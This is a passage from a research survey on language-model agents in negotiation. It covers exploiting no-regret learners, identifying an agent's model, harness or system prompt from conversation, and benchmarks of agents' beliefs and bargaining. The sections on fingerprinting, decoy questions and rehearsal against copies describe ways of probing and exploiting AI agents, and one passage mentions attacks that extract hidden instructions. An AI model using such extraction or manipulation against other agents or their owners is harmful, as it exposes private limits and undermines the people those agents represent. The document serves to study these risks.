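| 1–300 | $0 | Buys, gaining $25 each time | Buys, gaining $50 | Buys, gaining $100 | $0 |
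| 301–400 | $100 | Buys, losing $75, until its past gains run out | Buys, losing $50 | Buys, breaking even | $10,000 |
| 401–600 | $100 | Stops buying | Buys, losing $50, until its past gains run out | Buys, breaking even | $10,000 |

The seller earns $20,000, a third more than with the best fixed price. The buyer overpays because its running total for the high bid still includes the free items. When its value is $50, the buyer ends with no gain, which is no worse than never bidding, so it has no regret.

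The seller can offer more bids, with free and expensive periods at different times, so that the buyer purchases every item and ends with almost no gain at any value. Braverman and colleagues proved that the seller's revenue can get arbitrarily close to the full $30,000, apart from losses that become negligible over many rounds. The seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs, only that the buyer is mean-based. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to several competing buyers.

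The plan is risky for the seller, which gives away 300 items before it earns anything. In the two-bid example, its revenue does not catch up with the best fixed price until round 400. If the buyer leaves at round 300, the seller has lost the $7,500 it would have earned by then at that fixed price.

The buyer can also protect itself with a better algorithm. When it values the item at $50, it could act as it does when its value is $25 and stop buying at round 400, keeping about $2,500 of its gains from the free items. Braverman and colleagues designed an algorithm that has low regret relative to both every fixed bid and the buyer's own behaviour at every lower value. No seller facing this algorithm can earn more than a negligible amount above what the best fixed price would earn.

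Refusing to bid above the item's value helps the buyer less. Suppose the buyer pays what it bids, and the seller accepts only bids of $50 for the first 200 rounds, then also accepts $25. When the item is worth $100, a mean-based buyer keeps bidding $50 to the end because the $25 bid would need all 400 remaining rounds to catch up with the $50 bid's total profit. The seller earns $17,500, still more than it would earn with the best fixed price.

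### Beating the best commitment

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked when the same thing can happen in other games. They call the exploiting player the *optimiser*. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimiser can earn by committing to one policy, possibly a random one, to which the learner best-responds. An optimiser that knows both sides' payoffs can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. It only has to repeat a policy close to the best commitment until the learner adapts.

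In one of their games, the optimiser can earn more. Each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's, with 0.1 standing in for a small positive number:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the outcome (Bottom, Right), which gives it 2. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle, and the optimiser loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, Right gives it at most 0 on average, and Left always gives it 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

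Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest running total.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner's totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | Learner plays | Optimiser earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | 50, −500, 0 | Left | 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | 0, −450, 0 | Left | 0 |
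| 551–1,000 | Bottom | −450, 0, 0 | Right | 2 |

The optimiser earns 900, or 0.9 a round, and its average approaches 1 as the small payoff of 0.1 shrinks. Middle is the best reply to Bottom throughout the second half, but its total is so low after the first half that it takes the whole second half to recover. The learner has no regret. It ends with a total of 0, which is what it would have earned by always playing Middle or always playing Right.

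*Swap regret* measures this mistake by comparing what the learner earned with what it could have earned by replacing each action, wherever it appeared, with the best alternative for those rounds. The learner played Right 450 times, always against Bottom, and would have earned 1 each time by playing Middle instead. Its swap regret is therefore 450 and grows in proportion to the length of the game.

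A *no-swap-regret* learner prevents this. Across the rounds in which such a learner plays Right, the optimiser plays some mixture of its actions. Right must be close to a best response to that mixture, or the learner would have large swap regret. The optimiser therefore earns about what it would have earned by committing to that mixture, which can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same limit applies to the rounds in which the learner plays Left or Middle, and so to the optimiser's overall average. Deng, Schneider and Sivan point out that a known method converts any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one.

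Ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection when the learner has only two actions, or when the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount. Braverman's buyer had only two bids, but it had to choose one for each of three values, which gave the seller more to exploit. Neither kind of learning protects against an opponent that commits to a strategy. For example, a buyer that refuses every price above $1 can still drive down a no-swap-regret seller's price.

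### Planning against a learner and discovering its payoffs

An optimiser that knows a mean-based learner's payoffs can predict the learner's next move from the learner's running totals. It then needs a plan for shifting those totals profitably. The plan in the game above has only two stages, but finding a good one can be much harder. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a plan whose payoff per round is within a certain fixed amount of the best plan's. Their result covers a broad class of mean-based learners and holds even when the optimiser knows the learner's exact rule.

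The proof uses games in which the optimiser must prepare one of the learner's actions, by raising that action's total payoff, before it can profit from it. Some pairs of actions conflict, and preparing both makes the learner switch to an "alarm" action that pays the optimiser nothing. Choosing which actions to prepare is as hard as finding a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected, a problem that is hard even to approximate. The games grow with the number of rounds, so the theorem doesn't rule out easy exploitation in a small market. Planning is also easy when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The optimiser can best-respond to the learner's current probabilities each round, and its total payoff falls short of the best plan's by no more than the bound on the learner's regret.

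All these plans require knowing the learner's payoffs, which a trader rarely does. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, proved that an optimiser cannot always reach its Stackelberg value if it knows only that the learner has no regret. They describe two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the optimiser does, some no-regret learner can make it fall short of that value by a fixed amount per round in one of the games. The learner can make some misleading moves while keeping its total regret small, and those moves can hide which game it is playing.

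If the optimiser knows something about how the learner updates its choices, it can *explore then commit*. It first estimates how the learner responds to different policies, then uses one policy for the remaining rounds. That policy needs a safety margin, because the best commitment often leaves the learner indifferent between two actions.

In the earlier inspection example, the seller gains $20 from an inferior item that isn't inspected and loses $80 from one that is. At an inspection rate of 20%, it can send inferior items every time without regret. At 21%, each inferior item costs it $1 on average, and at 25% it costs $5. A seller whose total regret can reach $500 could therefore send 500 inferior items at 21% but only 100 at 25%. The buyer has to weigh the losses from inferior items against the cost of extra inspections. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar show that with the best margin, the optimiser's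 total shortfall grows in proportion to √(T × f), where T is the number of rounds and f is the bound on the learner's regret, plus the loss from estimation. With 10,000 rounds and f = 100, the square-root term is 1,000, or 0.1 a round, before constant factors.

They give two cases where exploration works. In the first, both sides have two actions, and the learner always shifts towards whichever would have done better against the optimiser's last move. Each shift reveals which action the learner prefers, so the optimiser can find the threshold where that preference changes by repeatedly halving the range. In the second, the optimiser knows the learner's update formula and step sizes. It tries each of its own actions repeatedly and works backwards from the changes in the learner's probabilities of choosing each action. Both methods assume that the optimiser can see those probabilities. A trader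 usually sees only the actions, so it would need more observations.

### What a learning algorithm offers its opponents

The learner, by contrast, must choose an algorithm without knowing what its opponent wants, and the opponent may study that algorithm before playing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues represent such an algorithm as a menu. Each item on the menu gives the frequency of every pair of actions, which is enough to calculate both sides' average payoffs and the learner's regret.

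In the three-action game, a mean-based learner's menu includes an item close to playing (Top, Left) half the time and (Bottom, Right) the other half. This gives the optimiser an average payoff of about 1 per round and the learner about 0. The item isn't on a no-swap-regret learner's menu, because Right is a bad reply to Bottom. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm's menu includes everything on it and possibly more.

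Extra menu items can help the learner if they attract opponents whose interests partly match its own. If an opponent departs from the pattern of play meant for its type, the learner can switch to a no-swap-regret algorithm. Without the no-regret requirement, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' method for finding the best menu becomes impractical when both the game and the number of types are large, but a learner that cares only about its worst-case opponent still has an efficient algorithm. They also cite a result that in some games, multiplicative weights is a poor choice whatever the learner believes about its opponents, because another algorithm does at least as well against all of them and better against some.

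### Do these results apply to language-model agents?

The theorems about learners describe programs that track their results over many rounds of the same game. A language-model agent that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones is not such a learner, so giving it free items in one deal can't make it overpay in the next. Across deals it follows a fixed policy, possibly a random one, and the relevant risk is that the prober's model of that policy is wrong.

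An agent that keeps a record of past deals may well learn from them, but a language model isn't guaranteed to have low regret or to follow running totals of past payoffs, so the limits on exploitation no longer hold. A no-regret learner eventually stops taking a deal that always loses money, while a language model might keep accepting it if the other side's messages are persuasive enough. The optimiser's guarantees also fail, because the agent may not settle on a best response even to a fixed policy.

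The proofs also depend on the game being long, because they leave out losses that become negligible over many rounds. A price negotiation may end after two or three rounds, which is too few for a seller to use half of them building up a buyer's running totals.

The results apply most directly to agents that leave bidding to a conventional algorithm. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing advertising auctions that found most bidders behaved consistently with no-regret learning, and they note that bidders may use commercial software for this. If a language model handles the conversation while a mean-based program sets its bids, a seller could lure the program with free items and then raise the price. The language model might recognise that the new price is absurd, but this would help only if it could overrule the program.

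## Can the model and instructions behind an agent be identified from conversation?

To exploit a counterpart, a prober must predict its behaviour accurately, and learning to do so during a live negotiation is slow and risky. A buyer that knew which language model ran the seller's agent might avoid much of that work. It could rent the same model, give it a seller's instructions and haggle with this copy thousands of times. A failed offer to the copy loses no deal and reveals nothing to the real seller. The buyer could then use its best strategy in the live negotiation, and perhaps against every other seller whose agent runs the same model.

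This rehearsal argument has four premises. The buyer has to identify the model and get access to a copy. The copy has to behave like the live agent, even though the buyer doesn't know the seller's instructions or control code. And practice against that particular model has to work better than practice against other models.

Access is usually easy because anyone can rent most commercial models and download many others. The exceptions are when a company trains its own private variant or a provider changes a model without renaming it. The other three premises need more evidence.

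### Four ways to learn about a hidden system

| Task | What the prober learns | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Which known model or set of instructions runs the agent | Labelled examples from every candidate |
| Fingerprinting | Whether two conversations came from the same hidden configuration | Training examples, which can come from other agents |
| Instruction recovery | The text of the hidden instructions | An agent that leaks them |
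| Model extraction | How to imitate the agent's behaviour | Records of its replies |

Many papers use "fingerprinting" for attribution as well.

Research on extracting models came before research on identifying them. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers of commercial prediction services could steal the models behind them. A logistic regression with d inputs, one of the simplest such models, has d + 1 unknown parameters. Each probability it returns gives one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for them. A large language model has billions of parameters and often returns only text, so identifying it is far easier than reconstructing it. LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and two co-authors published in 2025, sends eight chosen queries to an application and gives the answers to a trained classifier. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White,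 Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that LLMmap can distinguish 42 models, but that its queries include unusual inputs a watchful owner might notice. Researchers have since turned to ordinary conversation and to the way agents use tools.

### Identifying an agent from ordinary conversation

White and colleagues treat an agent as a base model plus a *system prompt*, the hidden instructions it receives before a conversation starts. They had a "detective" agent, running on a small open model, hold ordinary conversations with other agents. The detective steered the conversation without asking about the other agent's model or instructions. Most of the 70 topics were customer service, but some were negotiations, such as buying a used phone or haggling with a flea-market vendor. The experiment used six base models and 40 system prompts and produced 240,000 transcripts.

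A simple classifier identified an agent's base model from a few turns of conversation 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It used word and character frequencies, punctuation and message length. It also distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from its larger sibling GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time. But it chose among only six models, none of them a leading one, and it had been trained on labelled conversations from each.

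System prompts were harder to identify. The classifier averaged 91% accuracy when choosing between two known prompts, but a classifier choosing among many had difficulty exceeding 63%. The two-prompt classifier could almost always tell a prompt from a short summary of it, but its accuracy fell below 80% when the alternative was a paraphrase. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which is impractical when every owner writes different instructions.

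Fingerprinting avoids this problem because it doesn't need examples from the agent in question. White and colleagues trained a small language model to read two transcripts together and score how likely it was that the same agent produced both. They trained it on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. Both agents in every test pair ran the same base model, so only their instructions could differ.

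The main result is the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

| Conversations per agent | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

An AUC of 0.77 is too low to support a decision about a single counterpart. At one threshold, the method recognised 37% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 9.5% of the others. If one seller in a hundred used a configuration that the buyer had studied, a match at that threshold would be correct about 4% of the time. With fifty conversations per agent, the method recognised 76% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 7% of the others, although another table in the paper gives 90% and 1%. A buyer could have fifty conversations with an online shop's agent, but is unlikely to have that many with the agent of someone selling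 one bike.

Changes to the topic, detective, punctuation or sampling settings each lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. Shortening the conversation lowered it more, in one test from 0.87 with three turns to 0.69 with only the first. When another model paraphrased every reply, the AUC fell by 0.10, but using ten pairs of conversations brought it back to 0.94. A seller can therefore make fingerprinting harder by passing its messages through a second model, but this protects it less against a buyer that keeps coming back.

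The method also worked on five real airline chatbots. White and colleagues removed the airlines' names, randomised destinations and flight details, and left out the first turn. The AUC was still between 0.84 and 0.93, depending on how much text they combined. But airlines differ in their policies as well as their software, so these scores may partly reflect different baggage or refund rules.

The biggest limitation for a negotiator is that none of the hidden prompts set a lowest price. The prompts set the agents' style as concise, warm, formal or playful. Two sellers whose instructions differ only in their lowest price, $60 or $90, might write in exactly the same style.

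### Multiple-choice questions that reveal the model

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) identify models by their arbitrary preferences. Their method suits a website or marketplace operator, which can make a visiting agent answer questions before giving it information. The questions replace a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, so the agent has little reason to suspect their purpose.

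Capable models tend to agree on factual questions but often differ when there is no right answer. Four models all chose the lion as the most iconic symbol of Africa. When the question was simply to choose an African animal, their answers over 20 trials were:

| Model | Zebra | Giraffe | Lion | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
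| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Yan and colleagues generated 275 candidate questions and kept the 30 for which different models suggested the most varied answers. Another language model then removed options to make the questions more revealing. For example, four models all chose the same shape for a board-game token, a small human figure. With that option gone, they mostly chose four different shapes.

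The next step is to record how often each candidate model chooses each option, which gives its *preference distribution*. The estimated probability of an answer is

(times chosen + 1) / (number of trials + number of options)

The added 1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling out a model. The animal question had six options, including two that no model chose. The estimated probability of "elephant" from the 20 trials above is 19/26 (73%) for Claude and 1/26 (4%) for GPT.

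To identify an unknown agent, the method multiplies the probabilities of all its answers under each candidate model and picks the model with the highest product. In practice it adds logarithms, which gives the same ranking. One answer of "elephant" favours Claude over GPT by 19 to 1, and a second answer that favoured Claude as strongly would raise the ratio to 361 to 1.

Across 25 models, identification accuracy averaged 92% with five questions and 99.0% with ten. Grok 4.5 was the hardest to identify, at 93% with ten questions, because the method sometimes confused it with Grok 4.6. With 21 questions, accuracy was at least 99% for every model. When asked directly which model they were, the models gave the right name in only 8% of replies.

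Yan and colleagues also tested seven of the models inside four widely used agent programs, using the same reference data for all four. Accuracy averaged 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with thirty. It was lower for Claude Sonnet 5 inside the OpenClaw program, at 67% with ten answers and 96.5% with thirty. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

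The method can also reject models it has no data for, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. When 20 models were known and five were not, one setting rejected 90% of the unknown models and identified 95% of the known ones.

A language model without such tools is much worse at recognising others. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025. They identified the other model correctly 34% of the time when it came out early enough to feature in their training data, and 15% of the time when it didn't, though they recognised their own family well. Models also behaved differently when they knew the other model's identity. For example, when they explained maths problems to a weaker model, its accuracy was up to 10% higher if they knew its name.

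### Evidence from tool use

How an agent uses tools can also reveal its underlying model. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents small tasks and recorded how they checked their work, recovered from errors and handled conflicting requirements. The researchers identified the correct model out of 24 between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the *harness*, the control code and tools around the model. LLMmap was correct only 45% to 57% of the time in the same setting. But Wang and colleagues collected separate reference data for each of three harnesses and did not test their method on an unknown one.

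An agent's behavior can also reveal its harness. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for AI agents that attack computer systems. The services recorded signs such as how long an agent waited for a slow reply before giving up. These signs identified the right harness out of four 92% of the time, and the agents' writing and stated names identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. A seller could check for similar signs when a buyer's agent visits its website, and a prober that knew the harness could practice against a closer copy of the agent.

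### Recovering instructions and imitating behaviour

Hidden instructions can be more valuable than the model's name because they may state the lowest acceptable price. The literature that White and colleagues review includes attacks that hide a request for the instructions among harmless requests or exploit a model's tendency to agree with the user. Such attempts are easier to notice than ordinary conversation. The agent may also invent instructions. The prober cannot check them directly, but it could give them to a copy and use fingerprinting to see whether the copy's conversations match the real agent's. If the owner keeps the price limit in the control code and out of the prompt, the model cannot leak it.

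A prober can copy an agent's behavior without knowing its model or instructions. In model extraction, the prober collects the agent's replies and builds something that responds the same way, as the models in RevengeBench did when they reconstructed game-playing programs. Another method, *distillation*, trains one model on another's output. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared the action patterns of coding agents on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A model trained on another model's work differed from it by 0.25, about half the distance between other pairs.

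A prober with less data can ask a general-purpose language model to play the counterpart. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the record of earlier negotiations with the same counterpart and told it to respond as that counterpart would. Before each move, their agent drafted five options, played out the rest of the negotiation for each with this simulated counterpart, and chose the most profitable. With Claude, Qwen and Llama models in four negotiating roles each, the agent earned more on average in all 12 combinations than the same model did without simulation.

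The counterparts in these tests ran on Gemini, while the imitations ran on the same model as the rehearsing agent. For example, a Claude agent rehearsed against Claude playing a Gemini agent. Rehearsal can therefore help even if the prober doesn't know the counterpart's model, provided the prober has records of past negotiations.

### Does a rehearsed strategy carry over?

Liu and colleagues also analyse how errors in the copy affect a strategy's payoff in rehearsal. For each reply, the copy's error is the largest difference between the copy's and the live agent's probabilities for any set of possible replies. If the copy accepts $70 50% of the time and the live agent accepts it 54% of the time, the error is 0.04. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a strategy's average payoff in rehearsal differs from its average live payoff by at most the sum of these errors. With five replies, an error of 0.04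 each and $40 at stake, the difference is at most $8.

The strategy that looks best in rehearsal can fall short of the best live payoff by twice that amount, or $16, because the copy may overestimate one strategy's payoff and underestimate another's. Liu and colleagues omit the doubling from their bound, but a simple example shows that it is needed. Suppose two offers are equally profitable if accepted, and the copy accepts each half the time, while the live agent accepts one 54% of the time and the other 46%. A buyer that picks the wrong offer lowers its chance of acceptance by 8 percentage points, even though the copy is off by only 4 points on each offer.

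Hidden instructions can make the error much larger. If the copy always accepts $70 but the live agent is instructed to refuse anything under $90, the error is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Liu and colleagues also gave the same model seven sets of negotiating instructions. One told it to feign desperation, another to repay cooperation in kind, and another to refuse unfair offers even when refusing hurt it. No approach was best against all seven. A low offer that works on a copy of the model with neutral instructions might end the talks with one told to refuse unfair offers.

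Some models respond more to context than others. In the bargaining tests of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini rarely changed its approach between scenarios, while o4-mini was extremely sensitive to context. The benchmark TERMS-Bench, by contrast, found stable bargaining styles. A copy of an agent's model with the wrong instructions may therefore predict the agent's behavior well for some models but poorly for others.

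An agent's control code, or harness, can matter as much as its model. Oderinwale found that the action patterns of one model in two harnesses differed by 0.53, about as much as those of different generations within a model family (0.52). But the 0.53 figure comes from a single older model, and one of the harnesses made it follow the same sequence of steps on every task. Both figures come from coding, so they are only indirect evidence about bargaining.

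A careful prober would therefore rehearse against many copies with different limits, instructions and harnesses. These copies would form a type library and, as with any type library, the live agent might not match any of them.

Practice against one model can also help against others. Bergemann and colleagues trained a negotiator against GPT-4.1 because a fixed opponent makes learning more stable. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer against a seller running GPT-5.4, a model not used in the buyer's training. The trained buyer scored 0.41, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 when it played the buyer. Some of the benefit of practice therefore doesn't depend on knowing the counterpart's model. Neither this test nor the one by Liu and colleagues compares practice against the counterpart's model with the same amount of practice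 against a different one, so the extra value of identifying the model is unknown.

### What stays hidden when the model is known

A counterpart that identifies an agent's model learns almost nothing about the person the agent represents. In Anthropic's office market, the agent told to go easy on colleagues and the one told to lowball them may have run on the same model. A buyer that is certain of the seller's model still has no reason to think a minimum price of $60 is more likely than one of $90.

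Knowing which model the agent runs on can help the buyer interpret later evidence. Suppose the buyer rehearses with copies of the model and finds that those with a $60 limit refuse $70 one time in ten, while those with a $90 limit always refuse it. If the buyer initially considers the two limits equally likely and the live agent refuses $70, the probability of a $90 limit rises from 50% to 91%.

But an agent with a $60 limit and orders to hold out for $90 would also refuse $70 every time. The buyer would then be 91% confident in the wrong limit, even though it had identified the model correctly.

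## How well do language-model agents infer a counterpart's position and use it?

An agent can get a bad deal because it misjudges its counterpart's position or because it judges correctly but uses the information poorly. For example, a buyer's agent might correctly infer that the seller needs only $60 and still offer $90. The final price doesn't show which mistake the agent made. To find out, researchers need to know the counterpart's private limits and priorities, so several groups have built negotiations in which they set these themselves.

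### Thirteen models against a known counterpart

Zhang and colleagues did this in TERMS-Bench, a benchmark where the counterpart is a program that haggles over a single price. The program starts each negotiation with a reservation price, an urgency and a stance. Fixed formulas then set the odds that it accepts an offer, walks away or makes a counteroffer. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but has no influence on them.

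Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller. In a third of the negotiations, no deal could benefit both sides. Every model faced the same hidden facts and random draws, so differences in their results come from the models. Twelve of the models came out in 2026, and the other, GPT-4o-mini, came out in 2024.

The main score is the average share of the surplus that an agent captures when a deal is possible, with failed talks counting as zero. In the running example, a buyer that pays the $60 seller $75 scores 0.63. With each move, the agents also state their estimates of the counterpart's reservation price, urgency and stance. The belief error averages the errors in all three. The table shows eight of the models and a simple rule for comparison:

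| Agent | Possible deals reached | Share of surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 0.39 | none |

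The newer models almost always reached a deal when one was possible, so the deal rate barely distinguishes them. Among models with deal rates of at least 97%, the share of surplus ranged from 0.52 to 0.69. A fixed rule that ignores the counterpart and concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with each offer earned twice as much as GPT-4o-mini. The best models earned about 77% as much as the optimal policy that Zhang and colleagues computed for this counterpart.

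Models with more accurate beliefs about their counterparts did not reliably get better deals. Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error of the 13 models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest but captured more surplus than Grok. The leading models' belief error stayed flat or rose over ten rounds of negotiation, even though every round brought a new price and message. Most of the error came from misjudging the counterpart's stance. Selection may partly explain why the error did not fall, because easy counterparts settle early, which may leave a larger share of difficult ones in later rounds.

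All 13 models captured less surplus when the tone of the counterpart program's messages reflected its true stance than when a matching version sent noncommittal messages. The loss ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain badly. When they repeated the test with 11 models and price data from real Amazon products, the loss shrank for every model, by a median of 0.04. Knowing the usual market price may make an agent less easily swayed by how its counterpart talks.

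Each model also kept the same bargaining style when it met a different version of the counterpart. Some opened with an extreme price and stayed close to it, some opened that way but then conceded, and others accepted quickly. A prober that had met one of these models before could therefore expect much the same style next time, at least under instructions similar to those all the models received here.

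An agent's bargaining style did not predict whether it would respect its own limit. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was possible but sometimes went past its own limit when no deal was possible. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit.

### What the correct probabilities were worth

Zhang and colleagues used their three information conditions to split each agent's shortfall from the optimal policy into three parts. Suppose an agent earns an average of $20 on its own, $21 when given the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type, and $28 when told the type, while the optimal policy earns $30. Of the $10 shortfall, $1 is due to inference, $7 to uncertainty, and $2 to control, meaning failure to act well on known facts.

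Their results for four models, as shares of each model's shortfall, were:

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even from knowing the counterpart's type, so its main problem was how it bargained. Receiving the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type slightly lowered its earnings. Those probabilities closed 18% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, but only 1% for Claude Opus 4.7. These stronger models gained much more when they learned the type outright.

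The 130% figure is possible because the baseline, the optimal policy, does not know the counterpart's type and works from probabilities. An agent that knows the type can beat it, as Claude Opus 4.7 did.

This also changes how to read the "uncertainty" column. Even with the correct probabilities, which are roughly the information that the optimal policy uses, Claude Opus 4.7 still had 99% of its original shortfall. Its main weakness was choosing offers when several types remained possible. In the running example, such an agent might bargain well if it knew that the seller needed $60, but badly if it knew only that $60 and $90 were equally likely.

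### Sellers that knew what buyers wanted

In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, agents bargained over ten terms, including price, delivery, down payment, trade-in value and warranty. Each agent had its own random priorities. An informed agent also received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, negotiated for both sides in 100 trials of each of the four arrangements. A score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means the agent's ideal deal.

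| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Failed talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. These averages appear to cover only completed deals, and the informed seller completed fewer of them. If failed talks count as zero, the seller's average drops from 0.39 to 0.31, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56.

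The seller's loss is less certain than its failure to gain, because the drop in its score is less than twice what chance alone would typically produce. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another 2025 model, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016, a loss that could easily be due to chance.

The informed agents understood the list. One buyer noted before any offer that the seller cared little about the trade-in value or the down payment, so it could push for better terms on those. But when agents moved an offer towards what they thought the other side wanted, they usually got little or nothing in return on their own priorities. When only one agent was informed, that agent tended to get the least in return.

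When the two sides wanted different options for the vehicle model, interior, warranty or service package, sellers gave way in 63% to 91% of cases. They could have asked for a higher price in exchange, but when they gave way on the model or interior, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer gave way.

In the negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues studied, the final price followed the opening price much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price. This looks like *anchoring*, the pull of the first number mentioned. The researchers did not assign opening prices at random, so the opening price may not have caused the result. If it did, an agent might gain more by naming the first price than by learning its counterpart's priorities.

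As a simple remedy, they also had each agent write down, before every offer, something to give, something to ask for in return, and the resulting package. With both sides informed, failed talks rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller then offered accessories if the trade-in went back to $5,000. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's reversed the trade-in increase the buyer had asked for.

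The instructions may have encouraged some of this generosity. They told both sides that "Making a deal is important!" and, from the sixteenth turn, urged them to converge. But informed agents often conceded what the other side valued without getting anything they wanted in exchange, even though they were explicitly advised not to.

### From observation to belief to action

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read a model's belief about a hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy or secret card, from its internal activations. In four of five tasks, this decoded belief was more accurate than the one the model stated when asked. TERMS-Bench measures only stated beliefs, so it may underestimate what agents have inferred.

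Sobotka and colleagues tested the model's actions mainly in a repeated two-choice game against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The model could see every payoff and all the opponent's past choices. In about 95% of games, it earned less than it would have by playing the best response to its own decoded belief.

That percentage counts even tiny improvements, but the average loss was large. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. The best response to its decoded belief would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. The model played poorly partly because it preferred whichever action was labeled A, even when B was clearly better.

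Putting the decoded belief into the prompt changed what the models did, but it did not consistently increase their payoffs. TERMS-Bench found a similar result when agents received the correct probabilities. The models' beliefs responded less to new evidence as a game went on. By the tenth round, their belief changes matched those prescribed by Bayes' rule less than half as closely as they had at the start.

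These results come from three open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, playing simple games. The models were told to answer with only a single letter, so they could not calculate in writing before they chose. In GPT-5.4 mini, a 2026 model, the gap between belief and action mostly disappeared when there were two actions but returned when there were three.

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested stated beliefs in a setting closer to a market. Agents from two unnamed model families held 160 negotiations over job offers and supplier contracts, each with five terms. A single model answered 2,880 sets of questions about the finished transcripts, usually from one negotiator's viewpoint.

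The model identified the counterpart's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimate of the lowest score the counterpart would accept was off by an average of 23 points out of 100. Both sides' limits were 30% of their maximum scores, so an agent that assumed its counterpart's limit was like its own would have come close. The model's confidence was little help in spotting mistakes, averaging 0.54 when it named the right top priority and 0.52 when it didn't.

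Some of the model's errors came from projecting its own interests onto the counterpart. Li and colleagues gave the model a private stake, had it read a transcript as an outsider, and changed only the stake between readings. The model correctly named the counterpart's top priority 67% of the time when its own priorities matched the counterpart's, and 52% of the time when they were the reverse. A buyer that cares most about delivery may therefore conclude that the seller does too, regardless of what the seller has offered. Rewriting the counterpart's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by only 5 percentage points.

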